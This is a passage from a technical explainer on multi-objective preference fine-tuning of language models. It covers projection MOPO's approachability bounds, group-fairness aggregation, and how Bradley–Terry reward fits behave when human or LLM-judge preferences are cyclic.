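where R is an upper limit on the distance between V_{t+1} and Π_t. Multiplying out the square also produces a term with the product of the two vectors. We can drop it because the old average and the new reward vector lie on opposite sides of the boundary, which makes the product zero or negative. Each round therefore adds at most R² to t²·d_t². After T rounds, T²·d_T² is at most T·R², so

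d_T ≤ R/√T.

Running four times as many rounds halves the bound. The error in the example shrank faster, in proportion to 1/T, because the loop selected C in every round from the third onward.

If no policy reaches the target set, let δ be the smallest distance that any policy achieves. Enlarging the set by δ in every direction makes it reachable. From any average outside the enlarged set, the direction to the nearest point is the same for both sets, so the loop chooses the same weights, and the average ends up at most δ + R/√T from the original set. Yu and colleagues call such a target set δ-approachable, and their algorithms don't need to know δ in advance. In the example, δ is 0.141.

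Real training adds error because the reward functions are estimated from a limited number of comparisons. Xiong and Singh's bound contains a separate term for this error. Running more rounds of the loop doesn't reduce it, because that only optimises the policy more precisely for scores that may be wrong. Xiong and Singh also prove that, for a version that gathers new comparisons as it runs, the regret (its total shortfall from the best policy) grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

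The proof also assumes that step 4 finds the best policy for the given weights. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the classical guarantee doesn't apply directly to neural networks, because developers train them with approximate methods. The effect depends on the kind of approximation. If every policy found in step 4 comes within ε of the highest weighted sum, measured along a direction of length 1, the argument still works with the target set enlarged by ε, and the final distance grows by at most ε.

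An error proportional to the optimum is harder to control. *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (2025) shows that a player who can only solve the sub-problems to within a fixed ratio may be unable to approach the original set, but can approach a rescaled version of it. *An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process* (2025) extends approachability to a reinforcement learning method that updates its policy gradually, with a bound that includes a term for the limits of the chosen class of policies. Nobody knows how large these errors are for a large language model, so the proof explains why the loop moves in a sensible direction but doesn't guarantee how close it gets to the target set.

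### How high should the target be?

The threshold c defines what is acceptable, and it also affects the trade-off between objectives. If c is too low, many policies have distance zero and the method cannot distinguish among them. With c = 0.5 in the A/B/C example, the average of A and B lies in the target set after two rounds. The loop could stop there, although C is better on both objectives.

A very high threshold creates the opposite problem. Doubling the scores on the first objective puts A at (2, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (1.2, 0.6). Max-min training would mix B and C to reach (0.75, 0.75). The table gives the attainable vector nearest to the target set for p = −∞.

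| Target for both objectives | Nearest attainable vector |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | (0.78, 0.74) |
| 2 | (1.2, 0.6) |
| 10 | (2, 0) |

With a target of 0.8, the result is close to the max-min policy. With a target of 10, the method selects A, which scores zero on the second objective. The corner of the target set at (10, 10) is so far away that it lies in almost the same direction from every attainable vector, and that direction corresponds to equal weights. Training therefore maximises the sum, even though the formula is still written as a minimum. This is consistent with the bound of √m times the smallest possible shortfall, because the shortfall grows with the target c.

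A developer should therefore set the target slightly above what the model can achieve. The achievable level is unknown before training, but the loop's reward estimates help to reveal it. *Approachability in unknown games* (2014) studies the general problem of what to aim for when the desired set cannot be reached. Its strategies try to approach the smallest set that the observed rewards allow, rather than a set fixed beforehand.

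Thresholds partly solve the problem that the objectives' scores have no common zero. With p = −∞ and a separate threshold for each objective, adding a constant to an objective's scores and to its threshold changes nothing. For p between −∞ and 1, the constant can matter because it changes the shape of the p-mean. At p = 0 with equal weights, A has a mean of 0 and C a mean of 0.6. After we add 1 to the second objective, A has a mean of 1 and C a mean of 0.98. The units matter for every p below 1, and so does straight-line distance, which treats one point on the first objective as equal to one point on the second.

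### Several groups with different targets

Xiong and Singh extend the method to groups that agree on how to score each quality but weight the qualities differently. Each group n has its own target set W_n. Xiong and Singh consider two ways to serve all the groups with one policy.

The first, "consensus", minimises the distance to the intersection of the target sets, which contains the reward vectors that every group accepts. The loop stays the same, except that step 2 projects onto the intersection. The second, "malfare", lets each group measure its own distance d_n and minimises a power mean of these distances,

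(Σ_n ζ_n·d_n^q)^(1/q),

where ζ_n is the weight on group n and q is at least 1. With q = 1 this is the average distance. Larger values of q count the worst-served groups more heavily.

Suppose a majority of 80% weights the two objectives at (0.8, 0.2) and a minority of 20% weights them at (0.2, 0.8). Both groups use p = 1 and accept a weighted sum of at least 0.7. A satisfies the majority and B satisfies the minority, but no mixture of A, B and C satisfies both.

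| Goal | Best policy | Reward vector | Majority's distance | Minority's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfare, q = 1 | 50% A, 50% C | (0.8, 0.3) | 0 | 0.364 |
| Malfare, q = 2 | 12.5% A, 87.5% C | (0.65, 0.525) | 0.091 | 0.182 |
| Consensus | C | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.121 | 0.121 |

With q = 1, the majority gets everything it asked for and the minority bears the shortfall. The consensus solution does not depend on group sizes, because the intersection is the same whether a group contains 20% of the users or 1%. As q grows, the malfare solution moves towards C as well.

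*Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) proves that the same conflict can arise in Blackwell's repeated game, where a player may be able to approach each of several sets separately but not all of them together. In projection MOPO the sets always intersect, since high enough scores on every objective would satisfy every group, but there may be no policy that reaches the intersection. The groups' separate training results don't show whether such a policy exists.

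A larger q also weakens the guarantee. Xiong and Singh's error bound for malfare shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2q)), where T is the number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds, this factor is 0.01 for q = 1 and 0.1 for q = 2.

Both goals give everyone the same policy, even when each user's group is known. Brodkey and colleagues illustrate the drawback with two equally common types of user, whose utilities for two responses are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any policy that treats both types the same has an average utility of 0.5, whereas one that depends on the user's type can achieve 1. Brodkey and colleagues' groupwise method can serve the two types differently, and it needs no threshold c. Consensus and malfare remain useful when users can't be identified or when everyone has to receive the same answer, as in a public information service.

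### Learning the weights and choosing p

The developer still has to supply α for every group. Xiong and Singh propose to learn it from the objectives that raters choose to comment on. A rater compares two responses on one quality of their choice, such as safety, and a logistic model estimates the weights from the qualities chosen. A group that comments on safety more often would tend to receive a higher weight on safety.

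This uses information that is lost in ordinary comparisons, without requiring anyone to state a number. But people may also mention a quality because it is the most obvious difference between the two responses. If one answer is three times as long as the other, even a rater who cares little about length may comment on it. The estimate is only as good as the model's ability to distinguish how much raters care about a quality from how likely they are to notice it.

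*Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes later work on this problem that estimates how much data someone needs to learn a whole p-mean rule from past decisions, using either rankings or numerical ratings.

People may also disagree about p, because it sets how far gains for one objective or group can make up for losses to another. Kim, Moondra and colleagues compute a small portfolio of policies that includes, for every p from −∞ to 1, at least one policy close to the best for that p. A committee can then compare a few policies instead of debating the value of p. The work concerns reinforcement learning in general, where each objective often represents a different group of people affected by a decision.

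### Experiments with Llama-2-7B

Running the loop as described would require training a language model in every round. Xiong and Singh avoid this by training one specialist per objective and using MOD's product rule to combine the specialists' probabilities for any new weights. They call the result "nearly training-free" once the specialists are trained.

The experiments ran this version on Llama-2-7B for seven iterations, with 100 samples for each estimate of the average rewards. If each iteration needs one estimate, finding the weights for a new target takes only 700 responses. The practical version also differs from the theory by averaging the directions from successive rounds instead of the reward vectors, so it ends with one set of weights rather than a random choice among several policies. With a KL penalty, one set of weights can be enough, because every set has a single optimal policy.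 But the proof of the R/√T bound doesn't cover this shortcut, because it concerns averaged reward vectors.

Seven rounds are also too few for the bound to be very informative, since 1/√7 is about 0.38. The estimates are noisy as well. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, an average over 100 responses has a standard error of 0.1, which can noticeably change the direction when the policy is already close to the target set.

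In most settings, projection MOPO came closer to the target set than rewarded soups or MOD with fixed weights. In one setting, MOD was slightly closer, at a distance of 0.572 compared with 0.578. These results support the method's central claim that adjusting the weights helps a policy approach a given target. Projection MOPO minimises this distance, while the other two methods maximise a weighted sum, so the results don't show that it gives better answers in general.

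MaxMin-RLHF is a stronger baseline because it also chooses weights to protect the worst-served objective. For harmlessness and humour, its policy had a minimum average reward of 1.146, compared with 1.097 for projection MOPO. MaxMin-RLHF also did better in 3 of the 10 settings with several groups. So even at p = −∞, where the two methods have nearly the same goal, projection doesn't reliably beat training directly to maximise the minimum reward.

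The main advantage of projection MOPO is that a developer can change p, α, c or the list of groups and reuse the same specialists, whereas MaxMin-RLHF has to train the policy again for each new goal. As with MOD, though, all the specialists must run at the same time.

The experiments measure success by reward-model scores, so they can't show whether people would find the resulting answers acceptable. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classes projection MOPO as a distance-based method. It defines its own target sets by win probabilities, which don't require choosing a zero point or a unit.

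## Where do these methods assume transitive preferences?

In a February 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that the earlier methods for several objectives, including max-min games and distance methods, all implicitly assume that preferences are transitive on each objective and that a well-defined optimal policy exists. They are largely right about transitivity, though their list omits one exception. Whether an optimal policy exists depends on the definition of "optimal".

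### Any score implies an order

Suppose every response has a score s, and X beats Y exactly when s(X) > s(Y). If X beats Y and Y beats Z, then s(X) > s(Y) > s(Z), so X beats Z.

This proof covers any method that gives each response a number, however it obtains the number. With several objectives, each objective's scores imply a transitive order, and so does any weighted sum of those scores.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes more than transitivity, because it also constrains how strong the preferences are relative to one another. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the score differences are about 2.20 and 0.41. They add up to about 2.60, so A has to beat C 93% of the time. If A beats C only 70% of the time, the preferences are still transitive, but no Bradley–Terry scores reproduce all three win rates.

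### Where each method gets its scores

In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model both to fit each group's reward and to assign raters to groups. Consider a rater who picks A over B, B over C and C over A. The probability of these choices under a reward model is

σ(r(A) − r(B)) · σ(r(B) − r(C)) · σ(r(C) − r(A)).

The three differences add up to zero and log σ is concave, so the product is highest when all three differences are zero, where it equals 1/8, the same as chance. A model with scores of 2, 0 and −2 gives these choices a probability of 1.4%. Based on these choices, the algorithm therefore tends to assign the rater to the group whose reward model distinguishes least between the three responses, even if the rater was sure about every choice.

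DPA, the method of Wang and colleagues, assumes transitive preferences because it learns from ratings of single responses. A rater whose choices between pairs would form a cycle still has to give each response a number. Ratings can't contain a cycle, so the rater's cyclic preferences don't appear in the data.

Wang and colleagues point out that a scalar reward implies a total order, which is hard to justify for a diverse population, and they mention the Condorcet paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle. Their own example shows only ordinary disagreement, with two users preferring B to C and the third preferring C to B. DPA lets these users choose different directions v, so their orders can differ. But each user's order comes from the single number v·r, so DPA cannot represent a user with cyclic preferences.

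Projection MOPO assumes a Bradley–Terry reward for each objective. Xiong and Singh's "reward-free" version is reward-free only in the sense that it trains no separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley–Terry likelihood with DPO's log-ratios in place of the rewards, then recovers the reward vector from those log-ratios. The projection step needs that vector because it measures distances between scores.

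Their method for learning the weights α relies on scores as well. It assumes that a rater comments on quality i with probability proportional to

exp(α_i·|r_i(x,y_w) − r_i(x,y_l)|).

If strong preferences on a quality form a cycle, the fitted scores can be equal. The model then treats the responses as equal on that quality, although raters may agree about every pair.

More recent work still starts from scores. *Which Preferences to Train On?*, from October 2026, uses one scalar reward per objective.

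### Why an optimum exists anyway

None of these methods needs transitive preferences in order to have an optimal policy in the mathematical sense. Take a prompt with finitely many responses, each with a positive probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence is

Σ_y π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The function t·log t has second derivative 1/t, which is positive, so the divergence is strictly convex in π. The average reward is linear in π, so subtracting β times the divergence from it gives a strictly concave objective. The midpoint of two different policies therefore always has a higher value than the average of their two values.

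Exactly one policy is optimal. A maximum exists because the objective is continuous and the set of policies is closed and bounded. Two different policies can't both reach it, because their midpoint would then have a higher objective value.

Taking the minimum of several such objectives doesn't change this. Let f(π) be the lowest of the values f_u(π), let m be the midpoint of two different policies π₁ and π₂, and let u be the objective with the lowest value at m. Then

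f(m) = f_u(m) > ½f_u(π₁) + ½f_u(π₂) ≥ ½f(π₁) + ½f(π₂).

So the max-min objective is also strictly concave and has exactly one optimum. Projection MOPO also has exactly one optimum, as long as no policy reaches the target set. If two policies were equally close to the set, their midpoint would have a higher penalised reward on every objective than the average of their two rewards, and so would be closer. DPA has no KL penalty, so it can have several optima when responses tie, but some response always has the highest v·r.

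The argument is about the policy as a set of probabilities. Different network parameters can produce the same probabilities, and training may stop short of the optimum. The argument holds regardless of where the rewards came from, so even random rewards would have exactly one best policy.

Zhang and colleagues write that cyclic preferences leave no well-defined optimal policy. They mean that there is often no Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other response in pairwise comparison. A policy that maximises the fitted reward still exists, but the claim that people prefer it to the alternatives does not hold.

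### A cycle of 90%, 60% and 60%

In another example, labellers compare three new responses, again called A, B and C. They pick A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time, so each response loses to one of the others.

Suppose each pair appears equally often in the dataset. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks the responses by their total wins, as the earlier result on Borda counts implies. A wins 65% of its comparisons on average, C wins 50% and B wins 35%. The fitted scores, shifted to sum to zero, are about 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B.

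| Comparison | Labellers | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

The fit predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairs. It ranks A first because A beats B by a wide margin, although most labellers prefer C to A. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the trained policy gives A about 98% of the time. A model that always gave C would beat this policy about 60% of the time.

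More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because these scores already assume an unlimited number of comparisons. DPO doesn't help either, because it minimises the same Bradley–Terry loss, and a flexible enough model ends up with the same probabilities.

The ranking also depends on which pairs the labellers saw. If the dataset contains no comparisons of A with B, the scores can match the other two pairs exactly, and they rank B first, C second and A last. This reverses the ranking from the full dataset. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, leaving out one pair wouldn't change the ranking.

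Now suppose all three preferences in the cycle are equally strong, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. Every response wins half of its comparisons, so all the scores are equal and training returns the reference policy, even though the data contain a clear preference for every pair.

A divided population can also produce equal scores. In an example from *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024), half of the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, so each pair splits 50–50 in the pooled data. Someone who sees only the fitted scores can't tell this population from one that agrees on every pair but has cyclic preferences.

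With a finite dataset, the scores in the 90% cycle won't be exactly equal. At 100 comparisons per pair, sampling error typically makes two scores differ by about 0.1. With β = 0.1, the exponential in the optimal policy then makes one response about 2.7 times as probable as the other. The trained policy may therefore noticeably favour one response purely by chance.

### When preferences are transitive but the fit is still wrong

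A Condorcet winner can exist even when preferences contain a cycle. Zhang and colleagues note that the cycle may involve only weak responses, while one good response beats them all.

Conversely, transitive preferences don't guarantee that the fitted reward identifies the Condorcet winner. Suppose D beats E 55% of the time, D beats F 60% of the time and E beats F 95% of the time. These preferences are transitive, and D is the Condorcet winner because it beats both E and F. But on balanced data D wins 57.5% of its comparisons and E wins 70%, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks E first. E ranks first because it beats F so often, just as A did by beating B in the cycle.

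A stronger condition does make the ranking correct. Whenever X beats or ties Y, X must also do at least as well as Y against every other response. X then wins at least as many comparisons in total on balanced data. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition, but D and E violate it because D beats E but does worse than E against F.

### Where cycles come from

Cycles can arise when someone pools comparisons made by different standards. Suppose three responses score as follows on three objectives:

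| Objective | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 2 | 1 | A, B, C |
| Brevity | 1 | 3 | 2 | B, C, A |
| Friendliness | 2 | 1 | 3 | C, A, B |

Each objective has a transitive order. If we decide each pair by majority vote across the objectives, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one.

A cycle can also appear when the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly on each objective. Suppose A beats B with probability 73% on accuracy, 12% on brevity and 73% on friendliness, for an average of 53%, and B beats C and C beats A at the same average rate. A developer who pools equal amounts of data from the three objectives then gets a weak cycle, although no single objective contains one. If the scores were five times as far apart, each average win rate in the cycle would rise to 66%.

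This kind of cycle comes from combining comparisons or votes. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to "scalarizing multiple objectives into a single metric", which is too broad if it includes adding up scores. A sum gives each response a single number, so it can't produce a cycle. Here each response's scores total 6, so equal weights give a three-way tie, and other weights give some order. A rater who considers several qualities and gives one verdict per pair may be combining comparisons in their head.

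Cycles can also arise within one objective, because people or language models judge it inconsistently. If the 90%, 60% and 60% preferences are all about helpfulness, separating helpfulness from brevity won't remove the cycle. MaxMin-RLHF and projection MOPO keep objectives separate, so they avoid cycles caused by pooling across objectives, but each reward model still fits a single ranking to its own data. Zhang and colleagues found that asking a language model to judge one criterion at a time made cycles less common but didn't eliminate them.

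The boundary between the two sources depends on how finely the developer divides the objectives. "Helpfulness" may combine accuracy, completeness and tone, and combining them may cause a cycle in helpfulness. Each group in MaxMin-RLHF also contains many raters. If three equally common types of rater within a group rank responses in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, the group's majority preferences are cyclic even though every rater is consistent. Using more groups could separate these raters, but would leave fewer comparisons for training each reward model.

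*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes that people broadly agree on how to rank text by general quality, such as safety and truthfulness, but that preferences about style can form cycles. Its preference model therefore has a transitive part and a cyclic part instead of a single score. The paper compares this to the board game Stratego, where the pieces are strictly ranked but the mine creates a loop among three of them. The comparison only illustrates the hypothesis and isn't evidence about how people judge text.

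### An exception that merges the objectives

The list in Zhang and colleagues' paper doesn't include *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, although the two papers share an author, Zhiwei Steven Wu. The "Zhong et al." in the list is *Panacea*, by a different Zhong.

Zhong and colleagues learn from comparisons made by several parties, which can be individuals or groups, and know which party made each one. The main part of their paper assumes a Bradley–Terry reward for every party and combines the parties' average rewards with a power mean. This is the non-linear method that Xiong and Singh criticised. It needs a fixed constant to make all the rewards positive, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a different constant can lead to a different policy.

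A later part of the paper drops rewards and allows cyclic preferences. For each prompt, it uses the comparisons directly:

1. For each party m and each pair of responses, estimate the margin N_m(y,y') = 2·P_m(y beats y') − 1. It is 1 if the party always picks y, −1 if it always picks y', and 0 if the two are tied.
2. Average the margins over all parties, with equal weights.
3. Subtract an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger when any party has compared the pair only a few times.
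4. Find the randomised policy with the highest margin against its worst opponent.

With exact margins and no allowance, step 4 gives a von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy always exists. Halpern and colleagues explain that when majority preferences are cyclic, it spreads its probability over several responses in the cycle. No step fits a score to a response, so this part of the paper is an exception to the claim that all earlier methods assume transitivity.

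However, step 2 merges the parties into a single objective before the game begins. Suppose one party always picks A over B, and the other picks B over A 80% of the time. On average A wins 60% of the time, so if these are the only two responses, the policy always gives A and the second party always gets the response it likes less. MaxMin-RLHF would take into account the lower reward of the worse-served party, subject to the problems of comparing rewards, but averaging the margins loses this information.

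The method is also hard to apply to language models, because it treats every prompt and response separately and counts how often each pair was compared. Real responses rarely repeat. Zhong and colleagues prove that no opponent beats the policy by a margin of more than

8A·log(4MSA²/δ)·√(C*/n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here A is the number of responses, S the number of prompts, M the number of parties and n the number of comparisons per party, while C* measures how well the data cover the relevant pairs. Take three responses to one prompt, three parties and δ = 0.05. To guarantee that no opponent wins more than 55% of the time, the formula requires more than 3 million comparisons from each party. Such bounds are usually very pessimistic, so far fewer might be enough in practice, but the formula gives no useful guarantee for a language model.

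One of Zhong and colleagues' results does assume transitivity. A response is dominated if every party finds some other response at least as good. They prove that their policy rarely gives dominated responses, provided each party satisfies the stronger condition that D and E violated above. Some condition of this kind is necessary. If every party has the 90%, 60% and 60% preferences, they all prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Every response is then dominated, so no policy can avoid giving dominated responses.

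### Win rates against a fixed policy

Constrained preference optimisation keeps the objectives separate and doesn't need transitive preferences to have an optimum. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, choose one primary objective and set a minimum for each of the others:

maximise over π: P_K(π beats μ) − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref),
subject to P_k(π beats μ) ≥ b_k for every secondary objective k.

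P_k(π beats μ) is the chance that a response from π beats one from μ on objective k, and K is the primary objective. The behaviour policy μ generated the responses in the dataset, and π_ref is used only as the reference policy in the KL penalty, which has strength τ. Both μ and π_ref stay fixed during training.

Because μ is fixed, each response has an average win rate against it on every objective. Write this as s_k(y). The policy's own win rate is the average of s_k(y) over its responses, which is linear in π. The objective is therefore strictly concave, as before, and it has exactly one optimum if some policy meets all the minimums. This holds whether or not the underlying preferences contain cycles. The solution is

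π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp([s_K(y) + Σ_k λ_k·s_k(y)]/τ),

where the sum runs over the secondary objectives. Training raises λ_k when the policy falls short on objective k and lowers it when the policy has room to spare. As in max-min training, the developer doesn't have to guess the weights, but does have to choose the minimums b_k.

This differs from ordinary RLHF largely because of the choice of scale. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a general single-objective formula that averages Ψ(P(y beats y')) over responses y' from μ, where Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the average is the win rate, as in IPO. If Ψ converts the probability to log-odds, the formula gives standard RLHF and DPO, because under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds of a win are the difference between two rewards. With cyclic preferences, the log-odds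 are no longer differences between rewards, but the win rate is still the average probability that y beats a response from μ.

Win rates also have a natural zero point and unit, which avoids the arbitrary constants that affect max-min training. On every objective, a win rate of 0.5 means that the policy does as well as μ, so a developer can require a new model to be no worse than μ on harmlessness by setting b_k = 0.5. However, a narrow loss and a severe one still count the same in any single comparison.

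An error in the estimated win rates on the primary objective does little harm if the responses stay in the right order, but whether a policy meets the minimums depends on the values themselves. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore give more weight to data on which the policy looks worse, and require the resulting pessimistic estimate to meet b_k.

A win rate against μ still gives each response a single number, so it implies a transitive order by the same two-line proof. In the 90%, 60% and 60% example, that order depends on which responses μ usually generates. In the table, a comparison between two identical responses counts as half a win.

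| Behaviour policy μ | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | A |
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.57 | C |
| 80% B, 10% A, 10% C | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.43 | A |
| 80% C, 10% A, 10% B | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.50 | B |

Each of these win rates correctly measures how often a response beats one sampled from μ, which is useful to a developer who wants to replace μ with something better. It doesn't show whether another available response would beat the chosen one. When μ gives the three responses equal probability, the method favours A, as the Bradley–Terry fit did, even though C beats A.

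Zhang and colleagues therefore fairly describe the method as sidestepping intransitivity. Agnihotri and colleagues generated the labels for their introductory test on synthetic data from Bradley–Terry rewards, so the test couldn't have revealed the problem.

The limitation would be easier to see if a developer trained several models in turn, using each one to generate the data for the next. Suppose the KL penalty is weak and the first model always writes A. The second would learn to write C, the third B and the fourth A again. Each new model would beat the one before it, with win rates of 60%, 60% and 90%, but after three rounds the developer would be back at the first model.

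## How often are real preferences cyclic?

Training can cycle like this only if the judgements behind it contain a cycle. Strict cycles are rarer in careful measurements than papers on preference fine-tuning often assume, but they become more common as judges compare more responses.

### Individual people

Papers on fine-tuning often take their evidence for cyclic preferences from psychology. For example, *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky to argue that human preferences can be cyclic. May had already argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) that utility theory can't describe people's preferences in many economic situations, even approximately, because it requires transitivity.

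Studies like May's typically had each person compare every pair once, and then counted the cycles. Such counts are hard to interpret because someone who tosses a coin for each of three pairs, and so has no preference, still produces a cycle 25% of the time (2 of the 8 possible outcomes). In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) defined preferring one option to another as choosing it more than half the time. He wrote that, by this standard, May's study and six others had found no significant violation of transitivity.

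Tversky set out to produce cycles, using a rule that ignores small differences. Suppose an employer picks the more intelligent of two applicants if their IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. Three applicants have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and 6, 4 and 2 years of experience, respectively. The first beats the second and the second beats the third on experience, but the third beats the first on IQ. A labeller who picks the more accurate of two answers, or the shorter one if they are about equally accurate, could form a cycle in the same way.

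In the main experiment, people chose between five gambles. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Tversky showed the chances as sectors of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. He screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight whose choices already leaned towards the expected pattern, and had each compare every pair 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight had a cycle in their majority choices. One student preferred the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the gamble with the largest prize over the one with the smallest only 15% of the time.

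Tversky found significant violations of transitivity in five students. But he had selected both the gambles and the students, and he wrote that the experiments were meant to test whether reliable cycles can be produced, not whether people's preferences are generally transitive.

Later work disputes even the five. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) cites a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne that found only one of Tversky's violations statistically significant. Tversky had used a standard chi-square distribution, which isn't valid for testing a hypothesis made of inequalities such as "at least 50%".

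Regenwetter and colleagues also argue that a genuine majority cycle in one person's choices need not come from cyclic preferences. They describe a professor who always meets her student at whichever of two places is nearer to where she taught that day. From nearest to farthest, the meeting places are ABC from her first classroom, BCA from her second and CAB from her third. Over many weeks she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, although her preferences are transitive on any given day.

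If every choice comes from some transitive ranking, however the ranking varies, then

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The rankings that put A over B and B over C have a combined probability of at least P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1, and all of them put A over C. So the three win rates around a cycle can add up to at most 2. The professor's win rates add up to exactly 2. The 90%, 60% and 60% in the earlier example add up to 2.1, so no mixture of consistent rankings could produce them.

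Regenwetter and colleagues tested this kind of inequality on a large body of data:

| Data | Significant violations |
|---|---|
| Tversky's eight selected students | 1 of 8 |
| Pooled choices from earlier studies, including May's | 4 of 107 data sets |
| New experiment, 18 unselected students, three sets of gambles | 2 of 54 data sets |

Both violations in the new experiment came from the same person. At a 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about as many violations as the last two rows contain. In simulations, the test detected 77% of randomly chosen violating patterns and missed the rest. *Transitive Mate Preferences*, an experiment with repeated choices between potential partners, also found that transitive models explained the data better than intransitive ones.

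These results are stronger evidence for people's rationality than for reward models. A reward model trained on the professor's choices would still have a cycle in its training data. More data from her would average out random errors but wouldn't remove the cycle. Iverson and Falmagne's finding is more relevant to fine-tuning because it concerns the majority choices themselves.

### Groups of raters

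Ordinary preference datasets contain little evidence about majority cycles. For example, the InstructGPT labellers ranked outputs, and one labeller's ranking can't contain a cycle. Most comparisons also had only one labeller, so there is no majority to examine. Much of the argument about rater populations is therefore theoretical.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, assume that every labeller has a consistent ranking and ask how often the majority preference is cyclic. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so a population can be described by the share of labellers who hold each ranking. When the researchers drew these shares at random, about 6% of the populations had a majority cycle. That figure is a proportion of conceivable populations, and the proportion of real populations with a cycle may be very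 different.

For larger sets, they use the Luce model. Each response i has a positive weight λ_i. A labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. With at least three labellers, n responses, and weights that stay between two fixed positive limits, the chance of a majority cycle is at least

1 − c₁·exp(−c₂·n),

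where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance that a Condorcet winner exists also falls to zero, but more slowly. With three labellers it shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and with a large panel almost as fast as 1/n.

The theorem supports a narrower conclusion than Liu and colleagues' claim that reward models will almost certainly fail to capture human preferences. In the Luce model, a labeller ranks response i above response j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley–Terry model with scores log λ_i. If the weights λ_i differ, the population as a whole has no cycle. The cycles appear because a small panel is an imperfect sample of that population. They would disappear if the set of responses stayed fixed and the number of labellers kept growing, but the theorem fixes the panel and adds responses. Real populations can still have lasting cycles if they contain groups like the professor's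 three classrooms, but we can't tell from the Luce model how common such populations are.

### Why a cycle and a missing Condorcet winner differ

If there are no ties, a finite set of responses without a Condorcet winner must contain a cycle. Every response in the set loses to another, so we can start with any response and keep moving to one that beats it. Because the set is finite, we must eventually return to a response we have already visited.

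Preferences can contain a cycle even when one response beats all the others. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle, with win rates of 51%, 51% and 54%, while a fourth beats them with win rates of 53%, 52% and 51%. With exactly three responses, measuring how often cycles occur is the same as measuring how often no response beats all the others, because any cycle includes all three.

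Researchers looking for cycles only need to check groups of three. Suppose the shortest cycle had more than three members and started with A beating B and B beating C. If C beat A, these three would form a shorter cycle. If A beat C, leaving out B would also give a shorter cycle. Either way, the original cycle could not have been the shortest.

Both measures rise with the number of responses. Four responses contain 4 groups of three that could form a cycle, and ten contain 120. A Condorcet winner must also beat more responses as the set grows. The table shows how often each problem occurs if a judge decides every pair by tossing a coin.

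| Responses | At least one cycle | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 88% | 69% |
| 6 | 98% | 81% |

Adding a response cannot remove an existing cycle, but it can restore a Condorcet winner if the new response beats all the others. This is one reason cycles become common sooner than the absence of a Condorcet winner as the number of responses grows.

### Language models as judges

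Using a language model as the judge makes it cheap to compare every pair of responses. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) did this for answers to the AlpacaEval prompts from three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo each judged every pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the resulting preferences.

They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and treated some patterns of ties as violations too. If A beats B but both tie with C, for example, the result counts as non-transitive. Without ties, the rates fall sharply:

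| Judge | Violations, with ties | Violations, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 3.98–8.45% of prompts | 0.25–2.86% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.87–22.86% | 0.25–1.99% |

Each range covers four groups of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's rates were highest when the three models were about equally good, which is also when its verdicts were least certain. The right-hand column matters more for training, because a near-tie gives little reason to prefer either response.

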